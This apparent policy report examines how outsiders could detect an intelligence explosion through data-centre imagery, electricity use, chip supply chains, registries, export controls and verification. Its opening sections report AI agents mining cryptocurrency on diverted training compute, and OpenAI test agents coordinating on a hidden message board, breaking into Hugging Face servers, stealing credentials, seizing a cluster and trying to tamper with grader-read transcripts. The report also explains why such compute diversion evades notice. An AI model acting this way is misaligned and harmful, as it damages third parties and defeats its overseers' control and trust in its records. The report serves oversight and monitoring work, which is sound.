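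Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations coming from servers that researchers were using to train an AI agent. The violations included attempts to reach internal systems and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining, which uses computing power to earn digital money. The researchers first suspected a misconfiguration or an outside intruder, but the violations recurred at irregular intervals across several training runs. The researchers compared the times of the alerts with their training records and found that they matched episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. They could also see in the agent's logs that it had started the actions responsible.

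*Let It Flow* reports that the agent used some of the team's chips to mine cryptocurrency, "quietly diverting compute away from training", though no one had asked it to and its tasks didn't require it. The paper doesn't say how many chips were involved or for how long, so the loss could have been trivial. It describes the mining as a side effect of reinforcement learning, a more modest claim than Axios' headline, *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026). The evidence is the team's own, and the paper is mostly about training methods. Even so, the alerts matched the logs over repeated runs, which makes a simple misconfiguration unlikely.

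The scheduler's log would have looked normal, since the chips belonged to a training job and that job was running. The training curves, which track how well a model is learning, didn't give the first warning either. Stolen chip time could also go unnoticed in agent training. The paper explains that many chips sit underused while a few slow attempts finish, so a program that ran only in those gaps would hardly delay the training. A better clue would be a chip working hard when its job had nothing for it to do, but someone would have to be looking for it.

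### OpenAI's agents in July 2026

The incident at OpenAI, in which agents hacked into Hugging Face, was far larger. The company was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, with some of its usual safeguards switched off to measure the models' full abilities. An unreleased research model caused most of the trouble. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were looking for answers to the test and had set up their makeshift message board on a shared internal server.

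Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. Separately, agents gained administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster on 19 July. OpenAI found no effect on customer data or its products.

People and monitoring tools noticed parts of this several times before OpenAI stopped it:

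| Date in 2026 | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access | The runs continued |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged agents scanning the research network | Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and its message board, but on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Heavy use by the agents knocked out the shared server | Staff took it offline, fixed known weaknesses and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
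| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed a break-in | OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual account activity | OpenAI began stopping the test and connected it to the break-in the next day |

The agents had left their first message on 12 May, 68 days before the final alert. Nearly eight weeks passed between the internal team's first observation and the decision to stop. Detection was only part of the problem. The responders already knew about the message board on 27 June, but the leaders who dealt with the outage a week later did not realize that it existed or understand why it mattered. They treated the outage as an ordinary security problem and fixed the server. This also wiped the message board, but the agents had built a new one by 8 July.

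Hugging Face noticed the attack on its systems before OpenAI knew it was responsible. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events and concluded that an autonomous AI agent system was behind the break-in, but didn't know which model the system used. The companies made the connection by comparing evidence. OpenAI had found stolen credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced, and Hugging Face had found the name of an OpenAI server. If the agents had attacked a company with worse records, OpenAI might have needed longer to learn what they had done outside its network.

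Quotas were of little use here because each agent ran on compute that OpenAI had assigned to its test. The message board let the agents pool that compute across runs that were supposed to be independent. The figure of about 1,200 agents covers only 7 to 13 July, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a report for METR and the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research. OpenAI chose those dates as the scope of the outside investigation, so the count leaves out May and June, when the company missed the earliest warnings.

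Usage records might still have led someone to ask why so much compute was going into tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. There were 198 such tasks among ExploitGym's 898, and they made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to join the discussion when they spent more compute on reasoning. But the test deliberately allowed very large amounts of reasoning, so heavy use wouldn't have seemed strange by itself.

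The agents' attempts to tamper with their transcripts targeted the automatic graders. OpenAI found that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors read, and found little evidence that the agents were trying to deceive human reviewers. Still, an agent with administrator control of a cluster may be able to alter records stored there, so a company that wants to rely on its compute records has to keep copies where its agents can't reach them.

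OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. The monitors covered many training runs and most internal coding agents, but not these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. That estimate is probably too optimistic for future incidents, because OpenAI made it already knowing what kind of behaviour to look for.

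OpenAI now requires these monitors whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. It has isolated risky jobs more strictly and cut back their internet access. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and in late August its largest planned run was still on hold. Anthropic and Meta said after the attack that their models, too, had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

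OpenAI has also changed its rule for responding to alerts. In June, staff let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. For the most severe alerts, they are now supposed to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also building tools to halt evaluations across the company by type of job, agent or task. On July 23, it reported that it had shut down every job using the research model's family, but on July 29 it had to shut down one more version, which had been receiving little traffic.

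## What do electricity use and buildings reveal to outsiders?

A large AI data centre is easy to spot. It needs cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation, and most of this stands outdoors, where anyone with a satellite image can count it. From the cooling equipment, outsiders can usually estimate the computers' maximum power draw to within a factor of about 1.4. But they can't tell what the chips are doing. The company in the previous section that doubled its research compute by taking chips from customers would look the same in satellite images before and after. Small data centres are also much harder to find, and most of those below about 10 megawatts (MW), or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, blend in with ordinary buildings.

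### What satellites can see

Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, which the building has to get rid of. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its catalogue of large AI data centres lists three features that together distinguish them from warehouses and factories. Cooling units, which look like rectangles with fans on top, stand around the building or on its roof. Backup generators, usually diesel, sit in rows alongside. The substation, which connects the site to the grid, usually looks like a grey slab with boxes and cables on it, though in China it is often indoors. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* adds that sharper images can show power lines and pylons leading to the substation.

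The cooling units are the most useful of these because their size limits how much heat the site can remove, and so how much power its computers can use. At one Google building in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. It used a model to estimate their capacity at 210.5 MW, which is close to the figure of about 212 MW calculated from the water flow in a permit.

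Epoch AI could check its cooling estimates against a true figure in only two cases, and it came very close in both. When compared with less direct evidence, such as the number of chips on a site, its estimates fell between 77% and 118% of the reference value. That range probably overstates the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI adjusted the model using some of the same data. It expects 80% of its estimates of computer power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

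Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much larger error. Epoch AI once mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts (GW) of power, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside, although one can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips.

Other documents help to catch such errors. Diesel generators pollute the air, so data centres normally need air quality permits, which state the number and size of their generators. Epoch AI had six sources for the power of each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. Their figures ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

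Satellite images are most informative during construction. A data centre typically takes 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and outsiders can watch as the land is cleared and the foundations, steel frame, roof and cooling units are added. They can also use the images to check companies' claims. In April 2025 Khazna, a data centre builder in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures of its 100 MW site in Ajman were complete. An image taken less than three weeks earlier showed unfinished foundations, and the steel seemed to be nearing completion only in August.

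Once a site opens, ordinary images show little more than cars in the car park, but thermal images can show whether the equipment is running. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* describes a drone survey of a 50 MW unit with a reported start date of October 2025. All the cooling equipment on the roof was cold, so the unit wasn't operating yet. SynMax sells this kind of monitoring, but a cold roof is fairly strong evidence. DataCentreNews UK reports that the satellite company SatVu can take thermal images by day and night at a resolution of 3.5 metres, and that a future constellation could pass over a site up to 20 times a day. That might be often enough to notice a large site shutting down, which would help to check whether a company had kept a promise to pause.

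### How small a data centre can outsiders find?

In *How to Catch a GPU*, published in July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten of the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory asked how small a data centre can be before each method of finding it stops working. They were considering international agreements to limit AI, which would have to keep monitored chips within the rules, track new chips, and find any large undeclared data centres. They expect the search for undeclared data centres to fail first as smaller ones start to matter, because inspectors would already know where to find the monitored chips and the factories making new ones.

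Most of their argument is about cooling:

| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling equipment | How much it stands out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | A lot. The building needs only about 2,000 square metres, and just 3% of US commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Very little. Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets use the same equipment |
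| 100 | 0.1 MW | Small outdoor units, with the computers in a 12-metre container | Not at all. Some 43% of US commercial buildings have comparable air conditioning |

The drop in visibility has an economic cause, since the largest cooling equipment only makes financial sense above 5 to 10 MW.

Koopmanschap and Barten also cite a test of a program that Joshua Clymer wrote in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images. The program recognised every data centre above 10 MW in the sample but missed all four of the smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. Four sites are very few, and the sample had none between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the test can't show where in that range recognition begins to fail. The cooling argument supports the 10 MW figure better than the test does.

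Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the figure rests on a single public analysis, which shows that detection is possible at 10 MW but doesn't show that it is impossible below that. More effort might find smaller sites, and intelligence agencies may have unpublished abilities. The figure also assumes that nobody is trying to hide a site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten say that even facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents can't be ruled out, though concealing one at the top of that range would be difficult. They call their own treatment of concealment under-investigated.

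"Mostly detectable" may also be too optimistic for sites above 10 MW, because recognising a data centre in a picture is easier than finding one somewhere in a country. If a program wrongly flagged one building in a thousand, a search of a million buildings would produce a thousand false leads. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts could reliably find even very large data centres from images alone. Epoch AI usually starts its searches from a news story, a company announcement or an existing database. In one case it knew only that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi. It found them by looking for freshly cleared land and comparing the buildings with an Amazon site in Indiana.

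Some proposed rules would apply to far smaller facilities than any satellite could find. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose banning more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities, about 1/600 of the 10,000 mark. Rather than rely on satellites to enforce this, they would combine power monitoring with supply chain records, mandatory reporting, inspections, whistleblowers and intelligence work.

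The 10 MW limit hardly matters for the companies most likely to start an intelligence explosion, because their main data centres are tens or hundreds of times larger.

### The catalogue of known sites

Epoch AI estimates that its catalogue covered 46% of the world's AI compute on 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The share has probably grown quickly, since Koopmanschap and Barten put it at 15% in July, though they counted chips rather than computing speed.

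The missing half isn't necessarily hidden. Epoch AI prioritises the largest sites, has looked mostly in the United States, and generally leaves out data centres that opened before 2024. It acknowledges that many sites below 100 MW could together hold a lot of compute. A 60 MW site might be missing because nobody has looked for it, even if it would be easy to recognise.

Finding a data centre is often easier than learning who uses it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their compute from companies such as Oracle and Amazon, and which site serves which customer is often secret. Even for the Omaha site, which Google owns, Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists Google DeepMind as only a "speculative" user. The owner of a new 500 MW data centre could divide it between two AI companies and a bank, and outsiders might never know how much each one got. This is a serious gap in monitoring for an intelligence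 explosion, because a company could double its compute unnoticed by renting a building that outsiders had already catalogued.

### What utilities can see, and what happens when power moves

Satellites can photograph a data centre without anyone's cooperation. Aircraft and drones take much sharper pictures, but a government can bar them from its airspace. Sensors that pick up vibration or noise have to be close to the building, so they can only confirm a suspicion. Network traffic reveals little, because the heavy traffic of a training run stays inside the data centre. Electricity records are more precise than any of these, but outsiders can get them only if the utility shares them.

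The xAI data centre in Memphis shows how much a utility's disclosures can add to outside estimates. Epoch AI estimated the site's power at 200 to 500 MW from its cooling equipment. The local utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water, stated in May 2025 that the site was receiving 150 MW and had requested another 150, and it gave the split of the first 150 between two substations. The Federation of American Scientists saw a third substation in satellite images and correctly inferred from its size that it would supply about 150 MW, but it could do this only because the utility had already published a figure for a similar substation.

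A utility can also see how a customer's demand varies over the day. Most commercial buildings use less power at night, while a data centre's load is high and nearly flat. But the same is true of cryptocurrency mines, aluminium smelters, chip factories, paper mills and chemical plants. A utility would notice a steady 10 MW, but it couldn't tell from the load alone that the customer was running AI. At 1 MW, cold-storage warehouses and large hospitals look similar too.

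A new data centre doesn't always mean new demand on the grid, because the electricity may have had another use before. What people would notice then depends on where the power came from:

| Previous use or source of the power | What the utility sees | What outsiders might see |
|---|---|---|
| Another customer, such as a factory that closed | One customer's load falls and another's rises, while the regional total barely changes | Construction at the new site |
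| A cryptocurrency mine on the same site | A similar flat load, perhaps after a gap while the owner refits the building | New cooling equipment and building work |
| Generators on the site | Only the power that the site still takes from the grid | Turbines, their heat and their permits |
| Other computers in the same building | Little or no change | Nothing |

When power moves from one customer to another, someone who follows only regional or national totals will miss the change. But the new site needs a grid connection, so the utility and the grid operator learn about the site before it can draw any power. Some of this information becomes public. For example, MISO, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, reported on new loads in 2024, and Epoch AI notes that many of them were large data centres.

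Cryptocurrency mines converted to AI use would be harder to detect, because they already have the land, the substation and a steady power draw. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the US Energy Information Administration identified 137 US mining sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, and that some reached 500 MW. The combined capacity could run about 7.9 million H100s at 1.3 kilowatts (kW) each. A utility watching the meter might see no lasting difference after a conversion. Thermal images might not reveal it either, since a mine's cooling equipment and transformers also give off heat. But mining machines can't train AI models, so the owner would have to buy AI chips and probably rebuild the cooling, and the chip orders may be the best clue.

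On-site generators take part of the load off the utility's meter, but they are large, hot and usually need permits. According to the Federation of American Scientists, xAI had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines in Memphis, but in April 2025, photographs from a chartered flight showed 35. The company began removing the extra turbines after public complaints, and satellite images from October showed 12. Outsiders found a discrepancy that they might have missed with electricity meter data alone, though they already knew where to look.

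The most important change in the software loop is power moving between uses within a building, such as from customers to AI researchers, and nobody outside can see it. A utility could notice if idle chips started working hard, but the cause could equally be customers using the chatbot more.

### What 50 megawatts can do

Suppose outsiders estimate from the cooling equipment that a data centre can supply 50 MW to its computers. An H100 with its share of the server draws about 1.3 kW, so the site could run about 38,000 of them (38,460 before rounding). At top speed, in the 16-bit number format common in training, each one performs about 0.99 × 10^15 FLOP per second. With 40% utilisation, the site performs

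38,460 × 0.4 × 0.99 × 10^15 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP a day.

It would take about 76 days to reach 10^26 FLOP and about 18 hours to pass 10^24 FLOP, the size above which Scher and colleagues would ban training runs altogether.

The answer is only approximate. If the power estimate is off by a factor of 1.4 in either direction, the site could have 27,000 to 54,000 chips, and the run could take 54 to 106 days. A whole site typically uses about 1.3 times as much power as its computers, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, so if the 50 MW was measured at the utility's meter, only about 38 MW would reach the computers. That is enough for some 30,000 H100s, and the run would take 99 days. But Epoch AI believes that most of the largest training runs now use an 8-bit format, in which an H100 is twice as fast. That would cut the original estimate of 76 days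 to 38, if utilisation stayed at 40%.

Better chips change the answer more than any of this. Epoch AI estimates that the Omaha site has 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW of computer power, and projects 904,000 on 395 MW in the third quarter of 2028. Its computing speed would rise about 4.5 times while its power rose only 1.7 times. Here is what the same 50 MW could do with each mix of chips, keeping the 16-bit format and 40% utilisation:

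| Chips | H100-equivalents on 50 MW | Days to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| H100s | 38,000 | 76 |
| Omaha's estimated mix in September 2026 | 42,000 | 70 |
| Omaha's projected mix in 2028 | 114,000 | 26 |

With the 2028 mix, a site would need only 17 MW to finish the run in the original 76 days. A 10 MW site, about the smallest that satellites can reliably pick out, would hold almost 23,000 H100-equivalents instead of 10,000. The detection limit may stay the same in megawatts, but the amount of compute a site can hold while staying below it grows with every generation of chips. If the compute needed for a dangerous model also falls, it will be even easier to train one at a site too small to detect reliably.

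These figures are also only upper limits. The operator of a site that can perform 10^26 FLOP in 76 days might use it for one big training run, thousands of small experiments or answering customers' questions.

### Why ordinary growth hides the signal

A rise in data centres' electricity use is a less useful warning because their use is already expected to grow each year. The International Energy Agency's (IEA) November 2026 outlook projects that they will use about 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, twice the current level (Kitson, 2026, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*). Spread over four or five years, that increase would add 11 to 14 GW of round-the-clock demand each year, or another 50 MW about every day and a half.

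The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* found that electricity use rose by 17% across all data centres in 2025, but by 50% at those focused on AI. At 50% a year, electricity use doubles in about 20 months, so an AI company that doubled its power use over that time would only be keeping up with the industry. Even an intelligence explosion that relied on new hardware would stand out only if it raised electricity use faster than this, and a software intelligence explosion might never affect the trend.

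Plans for new data centres are just as hard to interpret, because there are already so many large ones that one more would hardly look like the start of an intelligence explosion. The IEA found that fewer than 100 large AI projects would together need 50 GW, roughly the peak demand of the United Kingdom, according to the Chinese financial site Eastmoney's *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负* (2026). In some of the main growth markets, planned data centres would need more power than the area's current peak demand.

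A sudden change in one company's electricity use would be more informative than a change in the world total, but outsiders would need to know which sites the company used and how much power it drew at each. The IEA has called for technology companies to disclose their energy use more systematically, mainly to improve its forecasts. Monthly figures for each AI company, including rented sites, would also show whether it was expanding faster than before, but not why.

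Scher and Thiergart (2024) conclude in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that tracking chips would be more reliable than searching for secret data centres. Improvements in distributed training, which links chips in different places, may allow many smaller data centres to work as one. An inspector could then find several modest buildings without realising they belonged to the same project. AI chips are also more closely tied than electricity to the activity regulators care about, and they come from few suppliers.

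## How much warning would new chips give?

An intelligence explosion that depended on better chips would probably give several months' warning, because the chips take that long to make and only a few companies can make them. Those companies would know first, and the public might hear nothing until the chips went on sale. Better software for existing chips could give much less warning, because it can reach a whole data centre within hours. American chip rules do little about this difference in warning time, since they mostly aim to keep chips out of China.

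### From design to data centre

To design a new AI chip, engineers write code describing what its circuits should do, arrange billions of transistors into a layout and simulate the result. They send the layout to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other companies. The foundry prints test chips on discs of silicon called wafers and, if the test chips work, starts volume production. Meanwhile, memory makers produce high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that can supply data as fast as the processor needs it. A packaging plant joins the memory to the processor, and another company builds the finished parts into servers.

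| Stage | Typical time | What could stand out | Who could notice first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 2 to 3 years | Simulated speed far above that of current chips | The designer |
| Test production | 6 to 12 months, or longer if a flaw turns up | Measured speed of the first working chips | The designer and the foundry |
| Fabrication | 3 to 4 months per wafer | A huge or rushed order, or an older design dropped early | The foundry |
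| Memory | About 6 months, partly alongside fabrication | An order that fits no known product | The memory makers |
| Packaging and final tests | 1 to 2 months | A sudden booking of packaging capacity | The packaging company |
| Installation | Weeks to months | Shipments and building work | Server makers and data centre owners |

These times are rough and the stages overlap, but a finished design would still probably need a year or more to reach data centres in large numbers. Nvidia announced its Blackwell chips in March 2024, changed part of the design that summer because too many chips came out faulty, and sold $11 billion worth in the quarter ending in January 2025. Anyone who read the announcement had about nine months' notice. But a company that designs chips for its own use, as Google does, doesn't have to announce them in advance.

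Davidson and colleagues point out that factories can start printing a new design within weeks. They estimate that printing as many chips as the world already has would take about 12 months, based on how fast Nvidia's AI chip revenue was doubling. A much faster chip would need fewer copies to have the same effect. Suppose all production switched to the new design and output kept growing at that pace:

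| Speed of the new chip compared with the average existing one | Production needed to double the world's AI compute |
|---|---|
| Same | 12 months |
| 2 times | 7 months |
| 4 times | 4 months |
| 10 times | Under 2 months |

So the bigger the breakthrough, the less notice people would get once finished chips appeared. One company could move even faster by buying up the first batches. But even the tenfold chip would first take months to manufacture.

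A large order is weak evidence by itself, because the whole industry is expanding and customers book capacity far ahead. A jump in speed would be stronger evidence. Nvidia's B200 came roughly two years after its predecessor, the H100, and has about 2.3 times its top speed in the 16-bit format, so anyone who tested a chip ten times faster than its predecessor would know that something unusual had happened.

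### What AI has done for chip design

AI has been helping with the design stage for several years. Google's AlphaChip places the large blocks on a chip. *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2021) reported that AlphaChip needed less than six hours to produce layouts at least as good as those that took engineers months. Google says it has used AlphaChip on several generations of its own AI chips, called TPUs. On one of them, Trillium, AlphaChip placed 25 blocks with 6.2% less wiring than human experts used, which helps but doesn't make the chip 6.2% faster.

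Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) tested the method in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* and found that an older search technique and a commercial tool generally did better. AlphaChip's creators replied that the researchers had skipped pretraining and used far less compute. Google's continued use of AlphaChip suggests it is useful, but outsiders can't tell how much better it is than the best alternative.

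Nvidia reported in 2022 that an AI-designed adder, a basic arithmetic circuit, was 25% smaller than the standard design software's version and just as fast. The H100's generation of chips contains nearly 13,000 AI-designed circuits. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, uses language models to write and improve programs. It found unnecessary bits in an arithmetic circuit for a future TPU, and Google's engineers confirmed that the simpler version worked. According to the AlphaEvolve white paper, though, ordinary design tools found the same improvement at a later step.

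In 2026, the start-up Verkor reported that its AI agent had turned a 219-word specification into a complete processor layout in 12 hours, with no human help. By Verkor's own comparison, the processor would be about as fast as a cheap laptop chip from 2011. The layout was for a simulated manufacturing process that universities use in research, so no factory could make the chip from it as it stands.

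None of these systems has designed a leading AI chip from start to finish. Davidson and colleagues expect AI to automate chip research later than software research, partly because much of the knowledge passes from master to apprentice at companies outside the AI industry and partly because testing new hardware requires physical experiments. If AI did cut the design stage from three years to three months, nearly all the remaining warning would come from manufacturing.

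### Why production is easier to watch than use

Very few companies can make a leading AI chip. Koopmanschap and Barten list the main bottlenecks:

- ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on wafers.
- TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all advanced processors and also dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory.
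- SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron are the only producers of HBM.

Inspectors at these companies' plants could count most of the world's new AI chips, then follow each one through testing and packaging to the data centre where it is installed. Koopmanschap and Barten think that this is technically feasible today, and that governments could halt production if tracking failed. They also think that nobody can currently build a secret factory for leading AI chips, because it would be too large and complex. But they don't consider whether the companies or their governments would agree to any of this. China would also need its own inspections, since the Chinese company SMIC makes AI chips for Huawei without EUV machines.

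Making new chips involves orders, invoices and shipments at half a dozen companies, any of which could notice something odd. If an AI company instead moves chips it already has from serving customers to research, the only record may be inside that company.

### What 20.2 million chips tell us

Epoch AI estimates how many AI chips exist and who owns them, mainly from companies' financial reports and analysts' research. Koopmanschap and Barten report a total of 20.2 million chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of these to the specific companies that owned them and attributed another 1.12 million to China as a whole. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners.

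Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace many of the 4.5 million chips without a named owner, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. A million H100s would draw about 1.3 gigawatts, including their share of server power, so they would be hard to hide in one place. They could instead be spread across about 130 sites of 10 megawatts each, which is close to the smallest size that satellites can reliably pick out. So the count can't rule out large undeclared projects, but it isn't evidence that any exist.

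Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts rented chips under the cloud companies that own them, so it doesn't show who uses them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that five American companies own over 70% of the world's AI compute, and that Google alone owns about a quarter. But Google divides its share among its own AI researchers, its other products and cloud customers such as Anthropic.

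The figures for China leave out smuggled chips, some of which may appear in the count under a buyer in another country. Epoch AI mostly counts chips when the vendor records the sale, which can be weeks or months before they start running. That lead time could give useful warning, but the public sees most sales figures only in quarterly reports.

### Registries and location checks

A chip registry, which is still only a proposal, would replace these estimates with records of where each chip is. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements, and seven of them include a registry. IFP wants the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency in charge of export controls, to track sales of American chips.

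A trusted server can check a chip's location remotely by sending it a message and timing the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within one millisecond can't be more than 100 kilometres away. Network delays make chips seem farther away than they are. CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is often sufficient to identify the country but not the building. A chip that is switched off can't reply, so inspectors would still have to visit some sites.

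The industry disagrees about whether chip tracking would work at scale. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chipmakers, called mandatory tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia is a member, but its representatives privately told Congressman Bill Foster that the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, but Nvidia's later actions support Foster's account. On 30 November the company said it would require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that specialise in AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software estimates location from server data and signal delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*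 (2026).

Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence monitors more than 100,000 chips. That is about 0.5% of the 20.2 million in Epoch AI's count. Nvidia also visits customers' sites after delivery to check that the chips are still there.

### Export controls in late 2026

A new BIS rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes three main changes:

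- Data centres that use advanced American chips need a licence to provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China or other countries under a US arms embargo.
- Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, with an exception for many customers based in the United States.
- Foundries and packaging companies have fewer ways to show that a chip from a designer without US approval falls outside the strictest controls.

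The last change could help people notice a surprising new chip, because foundries would have to look closely at an advanced design from an unfamiliar company, though a design from an established company would attract less attention.

Congress is considering three more measures. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, explains what each would do:

| Bill | Main provisions |
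|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Bans sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, restricts remote access, and gives Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips |
| Chip Security Act | Requires location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad |
| MATCH Act | Restricts sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment, and gives allies 150 days to adopt similar controls |

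On 9 December, all three were in the House's final version of the annual defence bill, which Congress was expected to pass within days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). The tracking might be fairly loose. A July 2025 draft of the Chip Security Act from the House Rules Committee would have allowed periodic audits or a company's own certification in place of electronic checks. In May, the Senate passed a bill to reward people who report chip smuggling, but it still needed the House's approval (Senator Warner's office, 2026).

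These measures could slow a Chinese project or make it easier to find. They would reveal much less about an American company using chips in the United States, where Davidson and colleagues think a software intelligence explosion would most likely begin.

### Faster software on the same chips

AlphaEvolve's other results show that software improvements can spread much faster. It sped up an important piece of the code for training Google's Gemini models by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%. It also found a better way to schedule jobs, which recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide compute. Google could use both on chips it already had, but it had to wait for a new TPU to use the simplified circuit.

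The company in the earlier example has 800,000 H100-equivalents drawing 1,000 megawatts. If better code made all its work 1% faster, the company would gain as much as from 8,000 extra chips, which would need another 10 megawatts. A 20% improvement would be equivalent to adding 160,000 chips and 200 megawatts, or a large new data centre. The company could install the code overnight without ordering anything from a supplier.

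If the company published the code, or someone stole it, other chip owners could start using it the same day. A registry would still show the same number of chips in the same places, even though they could now do more. Some software improvements depend on hardware, though. For example, the H100 can calculate directly in an 8-bit floating-point format that its predecessor, the A100, doesn't support, so code written for that format wouldn't bring the same gain on older chips.

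### Hardware outside the count

Epoch AI's totals cover chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, according to its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. They therefore leave out processors from start-ups and those Microsoft and Meta design for themselves. Koopmanschap and Barten also exclude consumer graphics cards and ordinary computer processors from their analysis, and leave open whether these could be used to break an agreement.

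Gaming cards could replace AI chips for some purposes, but less efficiently. Nvidia's RTX 4090 has about a sixth of an H100's top speed in the 16-bit format and draws up to 450 watts. Matching 10,000 H100s would take about 60,000 cards and up to 27 megawatts for the cards alone, so the site would be easier to spot than the H100 site it replaced. The cards also have less memory and slower connections, which makes them poor at training large models together. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that progress in distributed training would reduce this disadvantage.

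New kinds of AI chip could avoid the supply chain's bottlenecks altogether. The start-up Groq designed its first chip for inference and kept the memory on the processor, so the chip needed no HBM and none of TSMC's advanced packaging. GlobalFoundries made it with an older process that doesn't use EUV machines. Each chip holds only 230 megabytes, so a model with 70 billion parameters would need more than 300 of them even at one byte per parameter. That is awkward but workable, and because automated researchers run on inference, chips like these could run them. Inspectors would notice a large order for such chips only if they also watched older factories, and there are many more of those.

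## Can outsiders check what a known data centre is running?

Outsiders who know a data centre's location and size still can't tell what its chips are doing. Within one country, auditors who can demand records and threaten penalties could probably find out today. States that distrust each other would need equipment that mostly doesn't exist yet. Sensors tested in 2026 can distinguish training from inference on a single chip, but looking only for training would miss much of an intelligence explosion, because automated researchers are models running inference.

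*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four tasks. After the operator declares what its chips did, a verifier has to check that this work really happened, that the models and data have the properties the rules require, that the declared work accounts for all the compute at known sites, and that nobody has undeclared sites elsewhere. Someone could cheat by getting past any one of these checks.

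They propose six largely independent layers of verification, so that one can catch what another misses. The last column of this table also draws on Scher and Thiergart's estimates of development time.

| Layer | What it could show | What it exposes | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Which code and models each chip ran | Code, data and parameters, unless the analysis is confidential | Basic versions are common. Versions secure enough for rival states may take 3 to 5 years |
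| Network taps | Whether the data moving between chips, or in and out of the site, match the declared work | Fingerprints of the traffic, or the traffic itself | Designs only. Devices fitted beside existing chips may take 2 to 3 years |
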